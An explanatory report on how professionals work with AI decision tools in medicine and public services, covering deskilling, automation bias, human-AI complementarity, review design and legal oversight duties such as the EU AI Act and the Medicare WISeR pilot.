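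AI tools help trainees while the tools are switched on. In *EFFECT OF REAL‐TIME COMPUTER‐AIDED POLYP DETECTION SYSTEM (ENDOAID) ON ADENOMA DETECTION*, a randomised trial by Lau, Ho and colleagues, trainees' adenoma detection rate was 57.0% with the tool and 43.9% without it. In a smaller trial, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, six trainees missed 26% of adenomas with a tool and 39% without one. Neither result shows how well the trainees would later work without a tool.

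Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) did look at later performance in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, and found that endoscopists who had trained with a tool did better than those who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six endoscopists, so the result could easily reflect individual differences rather than the training.

The inexperienced Norwegians did not get worse after losing the tool, but their adjusted odds of finding a polyp had hardly improved despite about 17 more months of experience. Without a group that trained unaided over the same period, nobody can tell whether the tool slowed their improvement or they had already reached their usual level. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

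### What lost skill costs patients

An endoscopist working with a tool has to find the polyps it misses. Suppose that 100 adenomas come into view and the tool marks 80 of them. If the endoscopist confirms every correct mark, then:

adenomas found = adenomas marked + (adenomas not marked × share the endoscopist finds alone)

In this hypothetical example, the endoscopist's unaided detection falls from 75% to 60%:

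| | Found with the tool on | Found with the tool off |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss of skill | 95 | 75 |
| After the loss of skill | 92 | 60 |

The loss of skill leads to three more missed adenomas when the tool is on and 15 more when it is off. A hospital would struggle to notice three in its routine figures, so if it monitors only aided procedures, it could miss a serious decline until a breakdown, a cyberattack or a faulty update disables the tool.

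Patients in this example would be better off overall unless the tool was unavailable for more than half of procedures. The balance would be worse if the tool added little or tended to miss the same adenomas as the endoscopist. Taken at face value, the Polish figures are worse still, because even when endoscopists used the tool, detection was lower than before its introduction.

Deskilling could also make a tool look better in a trial than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in earlier colonoscopy trials, the endoscopists who performed the unaided examinations may already have become less careful from using the tool. This could happen in any trial where the same professionals handle both the aided and unaided groups, as in the Swedish screening trial and the Colorado child-protection trial. The Nairobi trial largely avoids this problem because it assigned clinicians, rather than patients,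 to the two groups.

### Countermeasures

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals have begun adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. The most common proposal is for physicians to work regularly without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the tool switched off, and auditing aided and unaided performance separately. They do not consider every loss of practice harmful, because an endoscopist who spends less effort spotting polyps may inspect the bowel more completely.

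Nobody has tested scheduled unaided work as a remedy for deskilling, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it is enough. The endoscopists in that study worked without the tool in 47% of the procedures counted after its introduction. If the decline was real, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. But the Japanese endoscopists, who also divided their work between aided and unaided rooms, showed no decline, so the effect of such a schedule remains unclear.

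Feedback on where endoscopists look has more direct support. GastroAGI's *EYE-SIGHT Trial* describes a randomised trial in which real-time prompts to look towards the edges of the screen improved adenoma detection without lengthening the examination. These prompts could counteract the narrower gaze seen with detection tools, but the trial did not test whether they prevent a decline in unaided skill after months of using such a tool.

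Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they accept advice, for example by having them commit to an answer first. In the Aberdeen breast-screening study, radiologists finished their normal reading first, so they kept practising on every case. A colonoscopy tool cannot easily wait for the doctor to finish looking, because it marks live video.

A hospital auditing unaided work would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. A large department could manage that, but an individual endoscopist could not. A benefits agency could audit unaided work more easily by occasionally asking caseworkers a question with a known answer before showing them the chatbot's suggestion. This would give them practice and show whether their own knowledge was fading.

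## When professional and tool together do better than either alone

Colonoscopy trials compare endoscopists with and without a detection tool. They cannot test the tool alone, because the software does not steer the camera. Studies in most of the other settings also lack at least one of the three figures needed to show whether professional and tool together do better than either alone: the professional's unaided accuracy, the tool's own accuracy and their accuracy together. The table gives the main results for all nine settings, with missing figures marked "no figure".

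| Setting | Tool's errors | Unaided performance | What the professional sees, and when | Effect on decisions | Effect on the people concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-benefit questions, Los Angeles | 24% of open questions, 15% of multiple-choice ones | 49% right | A suggested answer, next to the question | 57% to 76% right, depending on the suggestions' accuracy | No figure |
| Default judgments, Los Angeles | 7% of recommendations | 88% right | A recommendation with quotations, during the review | 94% right, and about a quarter faster | No figure |
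| Asylum interviews, Britain | 9% of summaries in the pilot, 22% in live checks | 54% of decisions satisfactory before the national rollout | A summary, before deciding the claim | 23 minutes saved per case; no figure for unscreened summaries' effect on quality | No figure |
| Clinical and social work notes | An important error in 25% to 31% of clinical notes | Inventions in 20% of physicians' own notes | A draft, after the conversation | Less burnout, small time savings; no figure for errors left after editing | No figure |
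| Child protection, Colorado | No single rate; 48% estimated chance of removal at the top score | 6% of investigated children had injuries | A score, after hearing the allegation | 11% of investigated children had injuries | Slightly less harm (*p* = 0.046) |
| Primary care, Nairobi | 4% of red-alert advice unsafe or inappropriate | Treatment errors in 57% of visits | A coloured response, after each entry | Treatment errors in 49% of visits | No clear change in treatment failure |
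| Sepsis, American hospitals | 38% of cases missed, 86% of alerts false | No figure | An alert, when a score crosses a threshold | Faster antibiotics in some trials only | 15% lower mortality in a Saudi trial of a simple rule, after adjustment |
| Breast screening, Sweden | No figure for the tool alone | 73.8% of cancers found by two radiologists | A score from the start, marks after the first look | 80.5% of cancers found, with 44% fewer readings | 12% fewer interval cancers, not significant |
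| Colonoscopy | No figure | Adenomas found in 37.4% of patients | Boxes on live video | Adenomas found in 44.8% of patients; possible loss of unaided skill | No trial has shown fewer cancers or deaths |

Most of the tools improved some measure of the professional's work. Far fewer studies looked for a benefit to patients or claimants, and the effects they found were small, uncertain or both. Only the two Los Angeles experiments give accuracy figures for the professional alone, the tool alone and the two together. The law students did slightly better than their tool, while the benefits caseworkers did much worse than theirs.

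The tools' error rates do not predict these results. Almost all of the Nairobi tool's red alerts gave reasonable advice, yet patients did not clearly recover more often. The Colorado score left great uncertainty about every child but may still have reduced harm, perhaps because the teams also had the new allegation, which the score did not use. In breast screening, a wrong score did limited damage because a radiologist still read every examination. But the nine settings differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what caused the results. Isolating causes would require experiments that change one thing at a time.

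### The average result across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Both analyses express differences in standard deviations so that they can combine experiments that measured different things.

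| | 2024 analysis, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of person and AI alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

All four results are statistically significant. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone. The second comparison is slightly harsher on the pair than it looks, because in a small experiment the better performer has probably also been a little lucky, which inflates the score the pair has to beat. An agency that must keep a human decision-maker may care more about the first comparison, since it cannot choose the tool alone.

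Results varied widely by type of task in the 2024 analysis. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was. Most of the decisions in the nine settings are choices between fixed options, while drafting a clinical note is closer to creating something.

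Whether the person or the AI was better to begin with mattered even more. Pairs gained 0.46 when the person was stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and reached 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. At classifying birds, they were 81% accurate on their own and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion.

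If that is right, complementarity will become harder to achieve as tools overtake the professionals who use them, but the evidence on timing is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 analysis again found a loss, but this result rests on only 171 of its 1,955 results because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review.

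*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B was much less accurate than GPT-4o when the models worked alone, but that the gap was far smaller when people worked with them. This fits the Los Angeles experiment, where caseworkers improved when the chatbot did, but by less.

People and AI can complement each other under favourable conditions. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems, and the teams did better than either people or AI alone. But the question writers had deliberately made some questions hard for people and others hard for AI, so each side had something to add. An agency's cases may not divide as clearly into those that are hard for staff and those that are hard for AI.

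### How radiologists weigh a tool's prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The researchers also provided an AI tool's estimate of the probability of disease for some cases, the patient's clinical history for some, and both for others. They counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the combined opinion of five specialists.

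The tool was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The radiologists did move their estimates about 18% closer to the tool's, but this improved accuracy when the tool gave a very low probability of disease and reduced it when the probability was intermediate, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, which the tool did not use, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

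The researchers trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the tool's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In simplified form, their model of how a radiologist updates is:

new odds of disease = radiologist's own odds × (strength of the tool's evidence)^*b*

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common such a prediction is among patients with the disease than among those without it. A radiologist who gives the evidence full weight has a *b* of 1, and one who gives it too little weight has a *b* below 1.

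Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. On its own, the tool's prediction would multiply the odds by 4. But the prediction mostly reflects the same shadow, so among X-rays that look like this to the radiologist, it should multiply the odds by only 1.25.

| How the radiologist uses the prediction | Calculation | New chance of disease |
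|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.25 × 1.25 | 24% |
| As independent evidence, with full weight | 0.25 × 4 | 50% |
| As independent evidence, with too little weight (*b* = 0.5) | 0.25 × 2 | 33% |

If doctors treat patients whose chance of disease is above 30%, this radiologist would now treat someone they had rightly decided not to treat. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. A radiologist whose only mistake was giving the tool too little weight would still move in the right direction, just not far enough.

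This helps explain why the same person can both over-rely and under-rely on a tool. It also suggests that a tool adds most when it uses information the professional does not have, as a risk score does when it condenses years of records.

### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether professionals correct such mistakes once they see the results. In two experiments, 223 physicians each decided whether to give a drug to 60 fictional patients, one at a time, and learned immediately whether each patient had recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was worthless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

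| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |

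In the first experiment, physicians treated about ten fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients than of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones. At the drug's real success rate, that would mean about five fewer recoveries. In the second, physicians came to believe in both a useless drug and a useless classification.

Following the classification also limited what physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. A hospital that relies on its staff to notice a faulty tool could have the same problem, because staff mostly see what happens when they follow the tool.

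The physicians had no medical history or prior knowledge of the disease, and nobody had told them the AI system was experimental, so some deference to it was reasonable. Their effectiveness ratings are harder to defend, because they had 60 outcomes to draw on. Physicians' attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how often they treated patients in the first experiment, so recruiting sceptics would not obviously help.

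### Looking dependent on the tool

People sometimes reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator would then decide who got better-paid work. The evaluator saw every worker's accuracy and, for a randomly chosen group, also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer.

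Workers switched to the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, because they rejected more recommendations without becoming better at choosing which to reject. Almog had told them that the evaluator cared only about accuracy, but they mainly feared appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. This fear had some basis, because when workers later rated one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

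Judges and senior doctors have more professional standing to protect than freelancers sorting images, so the effect could be larger in the nine settings. It also complicates monitoring, because a council that logs how often social workers accept a draft unchanged may catch careless ones but may also prompt careful ones to make pointless edits. In Nairobi, managers instead encouraged clinicians to act on the tool's warnings, by telling them how many red alerts they had left unresolved.

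### Judging the case first

Recording a judgement before seeing the tool's output should help professionals maintain their skills, but there is less evidence that it improves the final decision.

In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, then saw what they believed was an AI's answer and could revise their own. Correct advice on everyday cases raised the share of correct diagnoses from 74% to 87%. Wrong advice lowered it by 24 percentage points and made the doctors more confident, even though they had already committed to their own diagnosis. In one of their designs, Agarwal and colleagues also had radiologists judge each case alone before seeing the AI's prediction, and they found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses.

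People can also find it hard to give up an answer they have already recorded. The trivia teams answered each question before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the other system's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. The strongest teams were especially likely to do this. A professional who has just written down a diagnosis may treat the tool's agreement as confirmation, even when both have made the same mistake.

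### Confidence scores and known weaknesses

A confidence score is a tool's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that such scores made no significant difference on average. One reason is that the scores can mislead. In the trivia tournament, one AI system gave a wrong answer with 93% confidence while another gave the right one with 87%. When people and AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was little better than chance at showing who was right.

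Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, instead told people how accurate the tool had been on similar cases. They asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000. The tool was right for 80% of the people shown, and for half of its errors the researchers deliberately made the accompanying information misleading. Participants who received any information about the tool's performance did better than those who received none. Both confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases helped people tell when to follow the tool, and the latter worked slightly better.

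A benefits agency could do something similar by marking the topics on which its chatbot often fails, such as household membership. It would first have to find those topics, which is difficult. The software that Behzad and colleagues trained to predict their tool's errors was right only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

General warnings are easier to provide. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 students classified fictional tissue samples with an AI's help, and concludes that warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But such warnings could also make people more likely to rely on AI too little.

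### Explanations and training

The two large analyses reached different results on whether a tool's explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over unaided work than those without (*p* = 0.002), though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways. Generative AI may also give more useful explanations than the lists of influential factors that older tools produced.

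An explanation's content probably matters more than its presence. In the tournament, explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players also tended to trust explanations with quotations or wording similar to the question, even though neither indicated that the answer was right. The quotations in the Los Angeles court tool could create misplaced trust in the same way.

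Instruction alone does not seem to be enough. Agarwal and colleagues explained their tool to the radiologists, gave them its accuracy figures, showed them 50 examples and tested their understanding. The radiologists still misjudged how to combine its predictions with their own. However, nobody had taught them how to do this, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist with AI if radiologists knew how.

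Practice with the tool may do more. The trivia teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from learning about the AI. The players also soon found out which answers were right, which an asylum caseworker may never do. Physicians who received feedback still failed to learn from it. The Nairobi clinics combined feedback with coaching, and the share of visits with an unresolved red alert roughly halved.

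### Assigning each case to a person or a tool

If professionals are bad at combining a tool's advice with their own judgement, an organisation could assign each case to either the professional or the tool. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate whether the radiologist, the tool or both should diagnose each patient. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the tool alone, and seldom both.

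A hypothetical hospital with 1,000 cases shows why. The tool's prediction is clear-cut in 600 of them and uncertain in 400.

| | Right in 600 clear-cut cases | Right in 400 uncertain cases | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 582 (97%) | 280 (70%) | 862 |
| Radiologist alone | 552 (92%) | 340 (85%) | 892 |
| Radiologist with the tool, every case | 564 (94%) | 320 (80%) | 884 |
| Clear-cut cases to the tool, the rest to the radiologist | 582 (97%) | 340 (85%) | 922 |

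In the last arrangement, the radiologist and the tool do better across the whole caseload than either would alone, although no case gets both. This works because they are good at different cases and the hospital can tell in advance which cases suit the radiologist and which suit the tool.

There is still little experimental evidence that giving people and AI separate parts of a task helps. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments of this kind, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations was far from statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed better results, both against unaided people (*p* = 0.005) and against the better of person and AI (*p* = 0.031), but the experiments were not randomly assigned to divide the labour.

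People can make some of these assignments themselves. In part of the trivia tournament, AI teammates could answer without approval unless the team muted them. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it on, and these teams captured 79% of the greatest possible gain. However, 73% of the mutes came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost the team points.

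The best evidence from real work comes from Swedish breast screening, where the tool only determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. In the hypothetical hospital, by contrast, no radiologist sees the 18 clear-cut cases that the tool gets wrong. The hospital would need radiologists to read a random sample of clear-cut cases to find out whether that number was rising.

### How a better tool can make results worse

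*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically that a more accurate tool can make a person and a tool achieve less together. The result depends on how the person divides a fixed amount of working time.

In the model, the worker spends a set time preparing each task, the tool attempts it, and the worker then reviews the output for as long as they choose. Longer reviews fix more of the tool's errors but leave time for fewer tasks. If *a* measures the tool's strength, *t* is review time and *t*₀ is preparation time, then:

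chance that a task succeeds = 1 − e^−(*a* + *t*)

successful tasks = (working time ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)) × chance that a task succeeds

The worker chooses the *t* that would maximise successful tasks if their belief about the tool were correct. A worker who judges the tool accurately always gains from a better one. A worker who underrates it also gains, but more slowly, which resembles the plateau among the benefits caseworkers. A worker who overrates it enough cuts their reviews too far.

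The table applies these formulas to an eight-hour day with ten minutes of preparation per task. It assumes that a ten-minute review fixes 63% of the tool's errors and that the overconfident worker believes *a* is three times its true value.

| Tool's real success rate | Rate the overconfident worker expects | Their review time per task | Their successful tasks | Successful tasks with an accurate belief |
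|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 11.5 minutes | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 10% | 26% | 6.9 minutes | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| 18% | 45% | 1.8 minutes | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| 30% | 65% | None | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| 50% | 88% | None | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Improving the tool from 10% to 18% reduces the overconfident worker's output by almost three successful tasks a day and leaves the worker worse off than with no tool. The overconfidence stops mattering once the tool is good enough that reviewing is no longer worth the time.

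Qi and Wang did not test this theoretical result on real workers. It assumes that a worker's chance of fixing an error does not depend on which tasks the tool gets wrong, but professionals and tools often fail on the same cases. It also assumes that overconfidence persists as the tool improves, and that a failed task earns nothing but does no harm. In a clinic or an asylum office, a failed task can injure someone, so skipping reviews would cause harm that the table does not include, even with the best tool.

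The researchers suggest correcting workers' beliefs about the tool. An agency could do this whenever it upgrades a model, by showing staff a sample of the errors the new version makes in their kind of work.

### Fatigue and time pressure

Most of these experiments gave participants a quiet task and enough time, neither of which an emergency department offers. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a tool built on several LLMs. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one of which had the tool. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

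According to Yesil, doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Yesil attributes the decline in use within shifts to fatigue, which is plausible, but the reported figures relate use to hours worked, not tiredness. Use may also have fallen because departments became busier during a shift or because doctors had more patients to finish with before they left. Fatigue within a shift does not explain the fall over four weeks. Novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the tool was worth opening. The last explanation has some support, because doctors were much more likely to use the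 tool when consulting radiology (odds ratio 2.98).

A tool that doctors have to open is easy to abandon when they are busy. The Nairobi clinics dealt with this by replacing a button with automatic checks, but automatic checks can cause alert fatigue. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* lists workflow disruption and alert fatigue as reasons for poor adoption in acute care. Several of the remedies would add to the time pressure, since recording a judgement first and reading an explanation both take time. In the chest X-ray experiment, even seeing the tool's prediction slowed radiologists by 4%.

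Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that could distinguish some of these explanations. It separates the effect of using a tool for the first time from the effect of getting used to it:

effect after long use = effect on first use + effect of habituation

Researchers could randomly assign professionals to start using the tool on different dates, and some to stop on different dates. Others would have the tool throughout or not at all. Comparing new users with long-standing ones in the same week would show whether a drop in use came from experience or from a busier week. The work of those who had stopped would show whether using the tool had changed how they work without it.

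## Legal duties and liability when a person must review the tool's output

Most rules on AI tools in public services and medicine rely on a professional to catch the tools' mistakes, which the experiments show is hard to do. Some rules require only that a person make the final decision, while others also require that person to have the training and authority to reject a tool's output.

### The EU AI Act

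The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools that help authorities assess benefit or asylum claims, tools that help judges research facts and law, and many medical devices. Some listed tools can be exempt if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task and do not profile people. For example, a supplier might argue that summarising an interview is only preparation for a decision.

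Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The supplier must enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. If a listed system helps to decide a person's case, the organisation generally has to tell that person. The Act does not bind the British Home Office, but the barristers who gave an opinion on its asylum tools reached a similar conclusion based on the duty to act fairly.

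Neither article specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch. An organisation could train its staff about automation bias, and they might still follow wrong advice as often as before.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, a new regulation postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses but leaves the oversight requirements unchanged. The deadline for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is now August 2028. The Act takes full effect then, according to the European Parliament's timeline in *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more time.

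### Decisions a person makes and decisions a person signs

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but someone who has consented can still ask for a person to intervene and contest the decision themselves.

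Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The European Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

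If the court had accepted this, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made the decision. The court therefore ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, even though a bank employee may have been free to approve it.

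The court did not say how closely decisions must follow a score to meet this test. Decisions that match a score were not necessarily influenced by it. The published totals from the Wisconsin bail trial imply that, when the score recommended cash bail, the judge demanded it in just over half of cases if the score was visible and just over 40% if it was not. EU law does not apply in Wisconsin, but a recommendation with such a small effect would probably not meet the SCHUFA test. An agency that wants to show that its staff make their own decisions would need a similar comparison.

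Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may now make many such decisions, as long as they tell the person and let them object, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as religion, health and political opinions, which asylum claims often contain. A caseworker who reads the whole interview transcript is clearly meaningfully involved, but it is less clear whether this is true of one who reads only an AI summary, because most of the facts the caseworker considers have been selected by the tool.

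### American rules for agencies and medical software

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget classifies federal agencies' AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Unlike Article 22, this label can apply even if a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and offer human review or appeals. They had a year to comply, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind county agencies, state courts or private hospitals, which use most of the American tools in the nine settings.

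The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

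Tools that read mammograms or colonoscopy video fail the first condition. FDA guidance also treats software for time-critical decisions, such as many sepsis alerts, as a device, because a hurried clinician may not have time to consider other information. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its guidance on some software that offers a single recommendation. A tool like AI Consult, which gives a written reason with each alert, would be more likely to qualify for the exemption if an American clinic used it.

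The fourth condition concerns what professionals can review, but many will not review it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people never opened the sources behind an AI's answers.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the caseworker who reviews its output. If something goes wrong, the agency and the tool's supplier can blame the caseworker.

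Green proposes that, before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review this justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

A human reviewer can do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility and treating people with dignity. An asylum claimant, for example, may want a person to hear their case even if this makes the decision no more accurate. But these roles do not justify a tool that makes decisions worse. The paper also argues that lawmakers should specify the reviewer's role.

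Green's claim about people's abilities is also too broad. The law students in the Los Angeles court experiment corrected most of their tool's mistakes, and Allegheny's hotline staff narrowed the racial gap that the score alone would have produced. The benefits caseworkers were much less successful. The results vary so much that an agency can't assume its own reviewers will do well, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

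A more practical objection to requiring proof first is that unaided decisions do harm in the meantime. Green's proposal could delay a tool that would prevent some of the Los Angeles court's wrongful default judgments. But the delay need not be long. The randomised trial in Nairobi took about three months, and the Los Angeles court plans a year-long study before any permanent deployment. By contrast, the Home Office piloted its asylum summaries with specialist screening, then introduced them without it.

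### Clinician review in a Medicare pilot

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and people with disabilities, has traditionally required advance approval for few treatments. In January 2026, it began a pilot in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Doctors in those states must now either request approval for 13 kinds of service, such as epidural injections for back pain, or have their claims reviewed before payment. Private companies use AI to help review the requests.

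*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had driven two and a half hours to a clinic for injections every quarter for years. In February he learned on arrival that he needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every denial and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. Doctors and their patients can also appeal once a claim is denied.

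The methodology does not specify how long the clinician must spend or which records they must read. Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR model to target waste* reports that CMS officials gave no further details at a July 2025 session on the pilot. The omission matters because a licensed reviewer can approve denials almost without looking. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through an automated system, which Cigna defended as a way to speed up payment.

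The companies also have a financial reason to deny requests, because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves. CMS does not pay for denials that a doctor or patient gets overturned, and it reduces payments to companies with poor scores for accuracy and timeliness. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for records of the pilot, found that low scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%.

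Suppose that 200 of 1,000 requests fail the criteria and each denial that stands earns $100. A careful company denies only those 200 and earns $20,000. A careless one also denies 100 valid requests, 50 of which are overturned. Even if its payment per denial is cut by 10%, it earns 250 × $90, or $22,500. At that lower rate, it earns more than the careful company if at least 23 of its 100 wrong denials stand. The example leaves out the cost of handling resubmissions and the risk that CMS will remove the company from the pilot, both of which discourage wrong denials.

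According to EFF, two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, denied more than it approved. These numbers don't show how many denials were wrong, because the pilot targets services that CMS considers prone to waste. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved initially and 84% after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis that EFF cites in its complaint, as summarised by the AASM, a sleep medicine association. If those figures describe the same requests, reviewers reversed more than half of the initial refusals. That would suggest that reviewers did not simply sign what the software recommended, and that many of the refused requests had been wrongly refused or lacked paperwork.

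CMS has defended the pilot while criticising the companies. A spokesperson told KFF Health News in 2025 that the pilot served the goal of "protecting patients and Medicare dollars". Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March 2026 about "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS also challenged three other companies over problems such as backlogs and missing decision letters. One, Zyter, replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish whether any patient lost necessary care.

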